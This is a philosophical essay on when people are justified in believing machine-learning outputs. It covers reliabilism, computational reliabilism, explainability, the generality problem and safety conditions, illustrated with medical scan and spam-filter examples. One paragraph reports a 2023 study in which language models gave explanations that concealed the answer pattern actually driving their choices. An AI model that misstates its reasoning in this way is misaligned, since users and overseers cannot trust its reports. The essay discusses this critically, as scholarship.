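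Jack Lyons adds the condition that beliefs not based on inference must come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. A power that appeared suddenly fails this condition, and so does Truetemp's implant. The condition doesn't help with Bertrand's case, because he infers his belief from what he reads.

Another reply appeals to defeat. A belief can lose its justification if the believer has good grounds to doubt it or its source, and perhaps Norman should have noticed that he had no reason to trust a sudden conviction about the President. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that existing reliabilist replies fail, and favours a version of this one in which the grounds for doubt concern the belief's source.

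A reliabilist who accepts the defeat reply will often ask for the same evidence as an internalist. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot has heard that chatbots make things up. This gives users grounds for doubting a chatbot's answers, and they need some evidence that it is reliable to overcome that doubt.

Wallis rejects the counterexamples because most adults are sceptical of clairvoyance and bring that scepticism to the story. If Norman's belief comes from an unnamed, perfectly reliable process instead, Wallis finds it unclear whether Norman has knowledge. The app is a partial test of this suggestion, because it involves nothing supernatural and believing it still seems wrong, although people may be as suspicious of unknown apps as they are of clairvoyants. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, objects that BonJour relies on a questionable idea of what it means to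 form beliefs rationally and responsibly.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of computing had a practical reason to consider externalism. In 2009 Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from knowing them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which can involve more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. If justification required following each step, no one would be justified in believing the results.

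Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss replied in the same year that simulations don't require a new theory of knowledge. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, largely agrees about simulations. Scientists who simulate a pendulum know the equations, how to solve them approximately and when that method works, so they can justify the procedure even though they can't check every step. Scientists can read every weight in a neural network, but they usually don't know what general rules the weights implement or when those rules fail.

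Opacity doesn't refute internalism, however. An internalist can accept a test report as a reason for trusting a network, because a user can read the report without following the network's calculations. Opacity does prevent users from meeting the narrower demand that their reasons come from inside the algorithm.

### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced computational reliabilism in 2018 to explain how people can justifiably believe the results of opaque simulations. As Grote and colleagues describe it, the theory relies on four safeguards:

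1. Verification and validation, which check that a program does its calculations correctly and that its results match observations.
2. Robustness analysis, which tests it under varied conditions.
3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
4. Expert knowledge.

In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI. They argued that a doctor can justifiably believe the output of a reliable but opaque algorithm, but that this alone doesn't justify acting on it. For example, an accurate prognosis doesn't settle which treatment a patient should have, because the patient may value comfort more than a longer life.

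*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning in general. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. The system includes the people and practices involved in building, using and maintaining the algorithm.

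Durán adds that reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. A track record is only evidence of that propensity. A filter that has labelled five messages correctly has a perfect record, but may just have been lucky. A good filter that nobody has switched on already has the propensity, even though it has no record.

Durán groups what he calls reliability indicators into three types. One is technical performance, which includes accuracy, validation, benchmarking and error handling. Failings in these areas contributed to radiation overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop the overdoses.

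Indicators of scientific practice concern the expertise and established knowledge that go into an algorithm, and they can be specific to a place. Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of the cancer treatments recommended by IBM's Watson for Oncology matched those recommended by local doctors. This means that Watson's acceptance in US hospitals was weak evidence for trusting it elsewhere, although the mismatch alone doesn't establish that Watson was wrong.

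The remaining indicators are social, such as attempts to replicate results and debate among specialists. Durán's example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating matched the data, probably because hospitals had treated such patients more intensively. A doctor who concluded from it that these patients could safely go home would be dangerously wrong even if the model's prediction was true, so testing the model alone would not reveal the mistake.

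No single indicator is sufficient, and how much each one matters depends on the algorithm and its use. Durán admits that the theory doesn't yet include a way to weigh conflicting indicators. A hospital whose model has excellent test scores but puzzles its specialists would have to decide for itself which indicator to trust.

### Does transparency justify anything?

Durán's main opponents hold that a user is justified in believing an output when someone can show how the algorithm reached it. One tool for this, LIME, fits a simple model to an algorithm's behaviour near a particular case. If the algorithm predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and a lack of fatigue counted against it.

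Durán replies with the example of a network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on about 1,850 photographs. To check for overfitting, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original labels had some relation to the photographs. An explanation could identify the distances and curves in a face that led to the label "criminal". But Durán argues that it is circular to justify an output by the calculation that produced it, because the calculation shows how the network got its answer without giving a reason to think the answer is true.

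This argument is convincing against treating transparency as sufficient justification, but transparency can still provide evidence against a model. Grote and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns this has good reason to distrust the classifier, even if its test score is high. Explanations also need checking. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof that some popular explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Oh still defends such methods when scientists test the hypotheses the methods suggest, and classes this approach as externalist.

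The face classifier also creates a difficulty for Durán. If it really classified 95 per cent of new people correctly, its outputs would be true most of the time, and it would be reliable by Durán's own definition. Durán rejects it because it ignores everything that is known about crime. But a reliabilist can reject it without appealing to that knowledge, because the 95 per cent is the chance that the network rates a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's, not its accuracy. Even if it did label 95 per cent of each group correctly, in a town of 10,000 people with 100 criminals it would flag 95 criminals and 495 others, so about 84 per cent of the people it flagged would not be criminals.

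### Objections to the indicators

Grote and colleagues object that the safeguards based on expertise and past use assume a field already has settled standards, which learned models often disrupt. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. If experts don't know how to use a model properly, their acceptance of it is poor evidence that it is reliable. Computational reliabilism may then presuppose the understanding of these models that it is supposed to provide.

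Durán treats indicators as provisional and expects scientific debate to revise them. This answers the objection only in the long run, since users need guidance most while the debate is still going on. Where people agree on what counts as success, a trial can help before experts have settled how to use a model. The MASAI trial could do this by counting cancers, but there is no equally uncontroversial way to count good sentences.

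Grote and colleagues also point out that formal guarantees, which the first safeguard requires, are hard to obtain for deep networks. This problem is less serious than it seems, because a held-out test gives a guarantee for any network, though only under the test's conditions. And for a reliabilist, the lack of a theorem only removes one way to find out whether a network is reliable.

A record can also be worthless because of how someone compiled it. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and therefore that the gauge is right. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge does work, every step of her reasoning is reliable, so reliabilism seems to approve of a conclusion she never tested.

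People can make Roxanne's mistake with a language model. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then asks it to mark its own answers. If it repeats its original judgement each time, the user will record a score of 100. Reliabilists can reply that the same problem arises for any other theory that lets people trust a source, even eyesight, before they have evidence that it is reliable. Theories that never allow such trust seem to lead to general scepticism.

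Some philosophers would instead forbid investigations that could never count against the hypothesis. This rule excludes Roxanne's method but perhaps not having the model mark its own answers, since a model sometimes contradicts itself. Self-marking, like asking a question twice, exposes only errors that the model makes inconsistently. To detect consistent errors, the user needs a source with different errors, such as a dipstick in Roxanne's case or an expert's answers in the model's.

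### Instruments, experts or neither?

Grindrod groups beliefs based on algorithms with those based on instruments such as thermometers. People may be entitled to believe what others tell them without checking, because rational speakers normally aim at the truth. An app isn't a rational speaker, so its users need a positive reason to trust it. Reliability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for justified belief. The reason can be modest, such as having often found Google Maps right about traffic or having heard from a friend that it is accurate, and users don't need to think about it each time they use the app.

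Grindrod also allows a user to reason that a company wouldn't have released an unreliable app. That is a weak reason by itself, as Epic's sepsis model shows.

Grindrod sees a gap in responsibility when an output is wrong. A colleague who wrongly says that the road is clear can be blamed, but if the app makes the same mistake, nobody can be blamed in the same way. A driver who doesn't understand a thermometer can ask people who do, but often no one can explain exactly how a learned model reached its answer.

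Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but denies that any of the usual justifications explains why. A test record is not enough, because networks with equal scores can behave differently in use. Networks also differ from ordinary instruments. Seventeenth-century astronomers trusted telescopes without understanding optics, but a fixed physical process connected the image to the star. A lens bends light from an unfamiliar star in the same way as any other, whereas no known law determines how a network will treat an unfamiliar image.

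Trusting a network also differs from trusting an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but this is justified only because someone has examined the proof. Duede argues that even if a network had reasons for its outputs, no one could examine them.

Grindrod is more willing than Duede to rely on past success, partly because Grindrod has in mind users such as drivers, who soon find out whether there was a traffic jam. Duede is thinking of scientists who use a network to predict something no one can measure. They can't check the prediction, so they have to infer much more from the network's record. Duede's argument about experts also has exceptions, such as proofs written by a language model, which Lean or a mathematician can check however opaque the model is.

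### Language models as sources of knowledge

Language models are harder to classify because their output looks like testimony. The philosopher Ori Freiman argues that beliefs acquired from chatbots are neither instrument-based nor testimony-based. People read an instrument's signs, but they believe a chatbot because of what its sentences mean, and accounts of testimony usually assume a human speaker. Freiman proposes a separate category of technology-based beliefs.

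In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because it is produced with no concern for truth. A reliabilist asks only how often the output is true, and a thermometer can be reliable without any concern for truth. The argument would matter if trusting a chatbot were like trusting a person's honesty. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also rewards correctness, at least in those areas. The argument is still a useful warning that plausible wording is poor evidence of accuracy.

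Grote and colleagues ask how anyone could estimate the reliability of a model with no clear limits on its use, particularly if it may have been trained on much of the internet. A spam filter has one task and one error rate, but a chatbot might be right about almost all school chemistry and wrong about half the details of a minor poet's life. Someone who believes the chatbot on both subjects may therefore be justified on only one.

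A chatbot can also give reasons when a user asks for them, which seems to be what internalists want, though the stated reasons may not be what led to the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Those models are old, but the point doesn't depend on how often newer ones do this, because internalists require that the user have good reasons. A user who checks each step of a chatbot's argument has them even if the argument played no part in producing the answer, but a user who merely finds the explanation persuasive may not.

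### What theorems and benchmarks contribute

A reliabilist holds that the filter's reliability justifies the belief that a message is spam. A theorem or a test score instead supports the belief that the filter is reliable. The table shows whether a simple reliabilist and an internalist would consider the belief that a message is spam justified, leaving aside any grounds for doubt.

| Filter | Evidence the user has | Reliabilist | Internalist |
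|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Good test result | Justified | Justified |
| Reliable | None | Justified | Unjustified |
| Unreliable | Good but misleading test result | Unjustified | Justified |
| Unreliable | None | Unjustified | Unjustified |

The third row could describe a provider whose test messages had leaked into the training data without anyone noticing.

Reliabilism also gives statistical theorems a more natural role than some other theories do. The 95 per cent in Hoeffding's guarantee describes the testing procedure, not a particular interval. A reliabilist asks for exactly this reliability of the procedure, though it looks like a defect to someone who wants a reason to believe the particular interval. Sterkenburg's complaint that learning guarantees don't cover the particular filter is therefore weaker against reliabilism.

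For a reliabilist, the theorem's conditions must hold, but nobody has to know that they do. If future mail comes from the same distribution as the test messages, the provider's belief about the error rate is justified, even though no one can prove that the distribution will stay the same. Some externalists answer Hume similarly, arguing that if nature is regular enough, learning from experience is reliable and so gives justified beliefs. An internalist will reply that Hume wanted a reason to believe that nature is that regular.

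Durán's statements differ on whether users need evidence. By the 2026 definition, an output is justified if a reliable system produced it, regardless of what the user knows. But Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023) states that users are justified when they have identified the appropriate indicators. The employee at the untested provider would be justified by the first standard but not the second. The second is closer to what a hospital could require of its staff, but it requires believers to have accessible reasons, a requirement Goldman dropped.

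## Reliable over which cases?

Bertrand's belief in the unexplained app counted as justified or not depending on whether one described the process behind it as believing unfamiliar apps or as believing this particular one. The same difficulty affects every model output, because the process behind each output belongs to many types, each with its own success rate.

Suppose a hospital tests a program that reads scans on 10,000 past cases from two kinds of scanner.

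| Scans | Number | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 9,000 | 45 | 99.5% |
| Scanner B | 1,000 | 155 | 84.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

The program reports no tumour on a scan from scanner B, and a doctor believes it. If the process that produced the doctor's belief is believing the program, it is right 98 per cent of the time. If the process is believing the program about scans from scanner B, it is right 84.5 per cent of the time. A reliabilist who requires a success rate of 90 per cent would call the belief justified under the first description but not the second.

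### The generality problem

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny day and believes there is a maple tree nearby. The events in Smith's eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and these events belong to countless types, including forming a belief by sight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. People are generally bad at the last, because they can't see through most solid obstructions.

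Reliabilists therefore need a rule for picking the type that matters. Conee and Feldman say the rule must be general, because choosing case by case would be like explaining every horse race by saying that "the suitable type of horse" won. The rule must also classify beliefs plausibly as justified or unjustified, and it can't just sort them by how good the evidence for them is, since that would abandon reliabilism.

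Everyday categories of ways to form beliefs are too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Very narrow categories also fail. In one example, Jones identifies elms by counting certain notches on a leaf, dividing by six and looking for the magic number nine. His method is superstition, but if only elms have that many notches, the narrow type that starts from exactly this sight and ends in this belief always produces a true belief. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

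The hospital can also narrow the class further, to scans from scanner B taken at night or to those of patients over 70. In 2004 James Beebe proposed choosing the broadest type that no statistically relevant factor divides further. But if a program always gives the same output for the same scan, some combination of pixel values separates its successes from its failures. Dividing by every relevant factor then leaves only classes with success rates of 100 or 0 per cent, so a belief is justified exactly when it is true.

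Michael Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who defends a belief by citing a reliable source must say why the success rate they use for that source is the relevant one. Conee (2013) replied in *The specificity of the generality problem* that the original problem is specific to process reliabilism and a few similar views. Bishop's point seems right about people who rely on test scores, whatever their theory. But an internalist can naturally answer that the doctor should use the figure that takes account of everything the doctor knows. A doctor who knows that the scan came from scanner B should use 84.5 per cent, and one who knows nothing about the scanner should use 98 per cent. This advice is sensible, but it makes justification depend on what the believer knows, which Goldman's theory was meant to avoid.

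### The same choice in theorems and benchmarks

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any data distribution, so it doesn't determine which distribution matters for today's scan. It puts the program's accuracy at 98 per cent, plus or minus 1.4 points, for the mixture of scanners in the hospital's test, and at 84.5 per cent, plus or minus 4.3 points, for scanner B alone. Both statements are correct, and today's scan can count as a draw from either distribution. The same program would be 92 per cent accurate at a hospital that used the two scanners equally.

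Generalisation bounds involve the same choice of cases, since they apply to the distribution that supplied the training examples. Conformal prediction does too, because its 90 per cent coverage guarantee can hold overall while coverage is far below that for children. Benchmark makers choose a distribution when they decide which items to collect, but they usually don't mention that this determines whose cases the score applies to.

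An example in Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson's *Evidence in Classical Statistics* shows how little an overall success rate can mean for one case, even when all the probabilities are known. One type of urn holds 1 ruby, 98 scarlet and 1 black ball. The other holds 1 ruby and 99 black balls. You draw one ball from an unlabelled urn and guess the second type if it is black and the first type otherwise. This rule is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever urn you have. But a ruby ball is no evidence either way, because both urns contain exactly one. Under the rule you would still guess the first type, and the 99 per cent success rate gives you no reason to believe that guess.

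### Measuring reliability near the case in hand

Some reliabilists distinguish a process's global reliability, over all or many of its uses, from its local reliability, over situations linked to the one in question. Stefan Buijsman applied a local standard to machine learning in 2023. As Grote and colleagues summarise it, an output needs to be reliable only over a range of similar circumstances, but the range must be large enough that the model's success there is not accidental.

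Buijsman's reason is that image classifiers are unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. One classifier mislabelled 97 per cent of the possible poses of vehicles such as school buses, many of them tilted or overturned. Yet people seem justified in believing such a program's label for an ordinary photograph. A narrower type of process wouldn't explain this very well, because the user reads the output and believes it in every case. Buijsman therefore keeps the broad type and measures its success over a narrower range of cases.

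The range consists of every realistic input within a chosen distance of the actual one. One measure of distance divides the difference between two inputs on each feature, such as the patient's age, by how much that feature usually varies, then adds up the results. Because the range depends on the actual input, a program that guesses people's gender from photographs can be reliable for one face and unreliable for another. In a 2018 study, one such program was right for 99.7 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 65.3 per cent of darker-skinned women.

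Buijsman also restricts the range to cases with similar conclusions. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have a tumour, and the program misses 100 of them and wrongly flags 100 healthy patients. The program is right 98 per cent of the time overall, and 99 per cent of its "no tumour" reports are correct, but only half of its 200 "tumour" reports are correct. Buijsman would include the 100 missed tumours in the range for a "tumour" report, which lowers the figure to 100 out of 300, or 33 per cent. That seems the wrong figure for a doctor looking at a flagged scan, because a flagged scan cannot be one of the missed tumours.

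The choice of measure brings back much of the original problem. If the measure ignores the scanner, nine tenths of the cases near today's scan may come from scanner A, and the local figure will be close to 98 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent if the measure gives the scanner enough weight. The size of the range matters too. Someone who adds numbers instead of multiplying them still gets 2 × 2 right, so the method would look perfect over a range containing only that case. Buijsman rules this out by requiring a range of reasonable size, chosen without regard to where the process succeeds, but many ranges meet that requirement.

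The proposal does make the choice of measure easier to examine. A hospital can write down its measure before testing, justify it by what radiologists know about scans, and check whether other sensible measures give similar figures. The choice hardly matters if they do. A gap as large as the one between 98 and 84.5 shows that the scanner matters, but the hospital can't determine from reliabilism alone which measure is right.

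### Could the belief easily have been false?

If a clock has stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14, they have a true belief about the time and a good reason for it. Most philosophers would say they still don't know the time. One explanation is the safety condition, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would still be true in similar cases where the person held it. Had they looked a minute later, they would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

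Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that accurate models can fail this condition. A hospital might train a program to detect Covid-19 using X-rays of healthy patients from one public collection and of infected patients from another. The program then learns partly to tell the collections apart, for example by the space above a patient's shoulders. Even if the program is accurate in practice, a correct diagnosis may depend on where the patient stood. In an extreme case, if 2 per cent of patients have the disease, a program that reports "healthy" for everyone is right 98 per cent of the time, though its reports don't depend on anyone's health.

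Vandenburgh compares such outputs to a court case over a bus crash in which the only evidence against a company is that it runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. The company probably caused the crash, but the court should look for a witness before punishing it. On this view, people should keep inquiring into a claim, and not act on it, until they know it is true. A model therefore deserves full trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

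The link between action and knowledge is the weakest step. Doctors often start treatment on a probability, because waiting for knowledge could harm the patient. Vandenburgh's condition applies to accepting an output as settled, so a doctor who treats the program's report as one piece of evidence among several can use it without meeting that condition.

A safe model doesn't have to ignore every irrelevant feature. In Vandenburgh's example, a program must determine whether x is 0 or 1. It computes x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. An explanation tool could reasonably report that y influenced the calculation, but the output is correct for every combination of x and y. A safe model also doesn't have to resist every conceivable attack. People can learn from testimony even though a skilled liar could fool them, and an attack on a model matters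 only if it is likely where the model is used.

Deciding which cases are close is as hard as choosing a similarity measure. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels, but it could easily have happened. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the program would receive the same input for both patients, but this is a remote possibility. Vandenburgh suggests counting an alternative as close if it is likely enough given the output. For example, if one in 10,000 of a program's Covid diagnoses is really SARS, a correct Covid diagnosis can be knowledge, but if one in five is, even the correct diagnoses are unsafe. This version of safety resembles a local success rate with a threshold, and someone must still decide whether to count cases in the ward, the hospital or the country.

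### A possible conflict with statistics

In *Epistemic Closure in Science* (2018), Conor Mayo-Wilson argues that theories of knowledge widely endorsed in the sciences violate closure, the principle that people know whatever follows from things they know, if they know that it follows. For example, according to Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson, a researcher who uses standard tests naively can be committed to saying that data are evidence that smoking causes lung cancer but not evidence that it causes a disease.

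This could happen, for example, when researchers correct for multiple tests. Suppose that, if smoking had no effect on lung cancer, results at least as extreme as those observed would occur 3 per cent of the time. That is below the usual 5 per cent threshold. But if researchers test ten diseases and want to conclude that smoking causes at least one of them, a common correction requires at least one result below 0.5 per cent, and the lung cancer result is above that.

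Grote and colleagues cite Mayo-Wilson's argument when they ask whether conditions like safety fit good statistical practice, although the argument is not aimed at safety in particular. Defenders of safety usually see it as an advantage that safety preserves closure. If scientific methods violate closure, either the safety condition or the usual interpretation of those methods needs to change.

Genin, in *Tracking and Statistical Knowledge*, finds a more direct conflict. Safety fits hypothesis tests well. Suppose the hospital tests whether the program's accuracy exceeds 95 per cent, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false "yes". If the test is likely to give "yes", the accuracy is above 95 per cent. Safety fits confidence intervals less well. The hospital's interval runs from 96.6 to 99.4 per cent. If the true accuracy were 96.5, this interval would be wrong, but new tests would usually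 give intervals that overlap it. The hospital could therefore easily have reached a compatible conclusion even though its interval was wrong. On Genin's definition, this makes belief in the interval unsafe, even though the method succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time.

This matters for models because the error bars on a benchmark score are usually confidence intervals. It seems more reasonable to doubt that knowing a long-run rate requires safety in this sense than to give up error bars. Genin's definition is also only one way to define safety for intervals. An interval can be read as the list of values that a test would not reject, which brings it closer to the case that safety handles well.

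### How far subgroup tests can go

Separate scores for subgroups are the usual practical substitute for a local range. They work well for scanner B, which has 1,000 test scans, but narrower groups soon contain too few scans. If the hospital divides its 10,000 scans into 100 equal groups, Hoeffding's margin for each is 13.6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 460,000 scans in total. Ten yes–no facts about each patient define 1,024 groups, averaging about ten scans each. If the program is right only 84.5 per cent of the time in a group, ten scans from that group would still show no errors almost one time in five.

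Small groups also produce false alarms. If the program's true error rate is 2 per cent in each of the 100 groups, there is still a 79 per cent chance that at least one group of 100 scans will contain six or more errors, when two are expected. Once a hospital corrects for the number of groups, as in the smoking example, a high error count in one group may no longer count as evidence that the program does badly for any group. Statistical models can instead combine data from related groups, but their estimates again depend on a similarity measure, in this case an assumption about which groups are alike.

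Researchers can also create close cases instead of waiting for them. Vandenburgh describes researchers who combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays and found that a Covid detector did worse on the altered images. Such a test doesn't need a large subgroup, but as with most stress tests, someone must suspect the problem first. A program may also fail on altered images because they look artificial.

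Real scans can sometimes serve the same purpose. The hospital's table doesn't show that scanner B causes the errors, since B may be the machine in the emergency department, where patients are sicker and move more. Scanning a few hundred patients on both machines would separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of the patients. If the scanner causes the errors, the doctor can send today's patient to scanner A. If the errors come from differences between the patients, a new scan on scanner A may be no easier for the program to read, and the 99.5 per cent would not apply to it.
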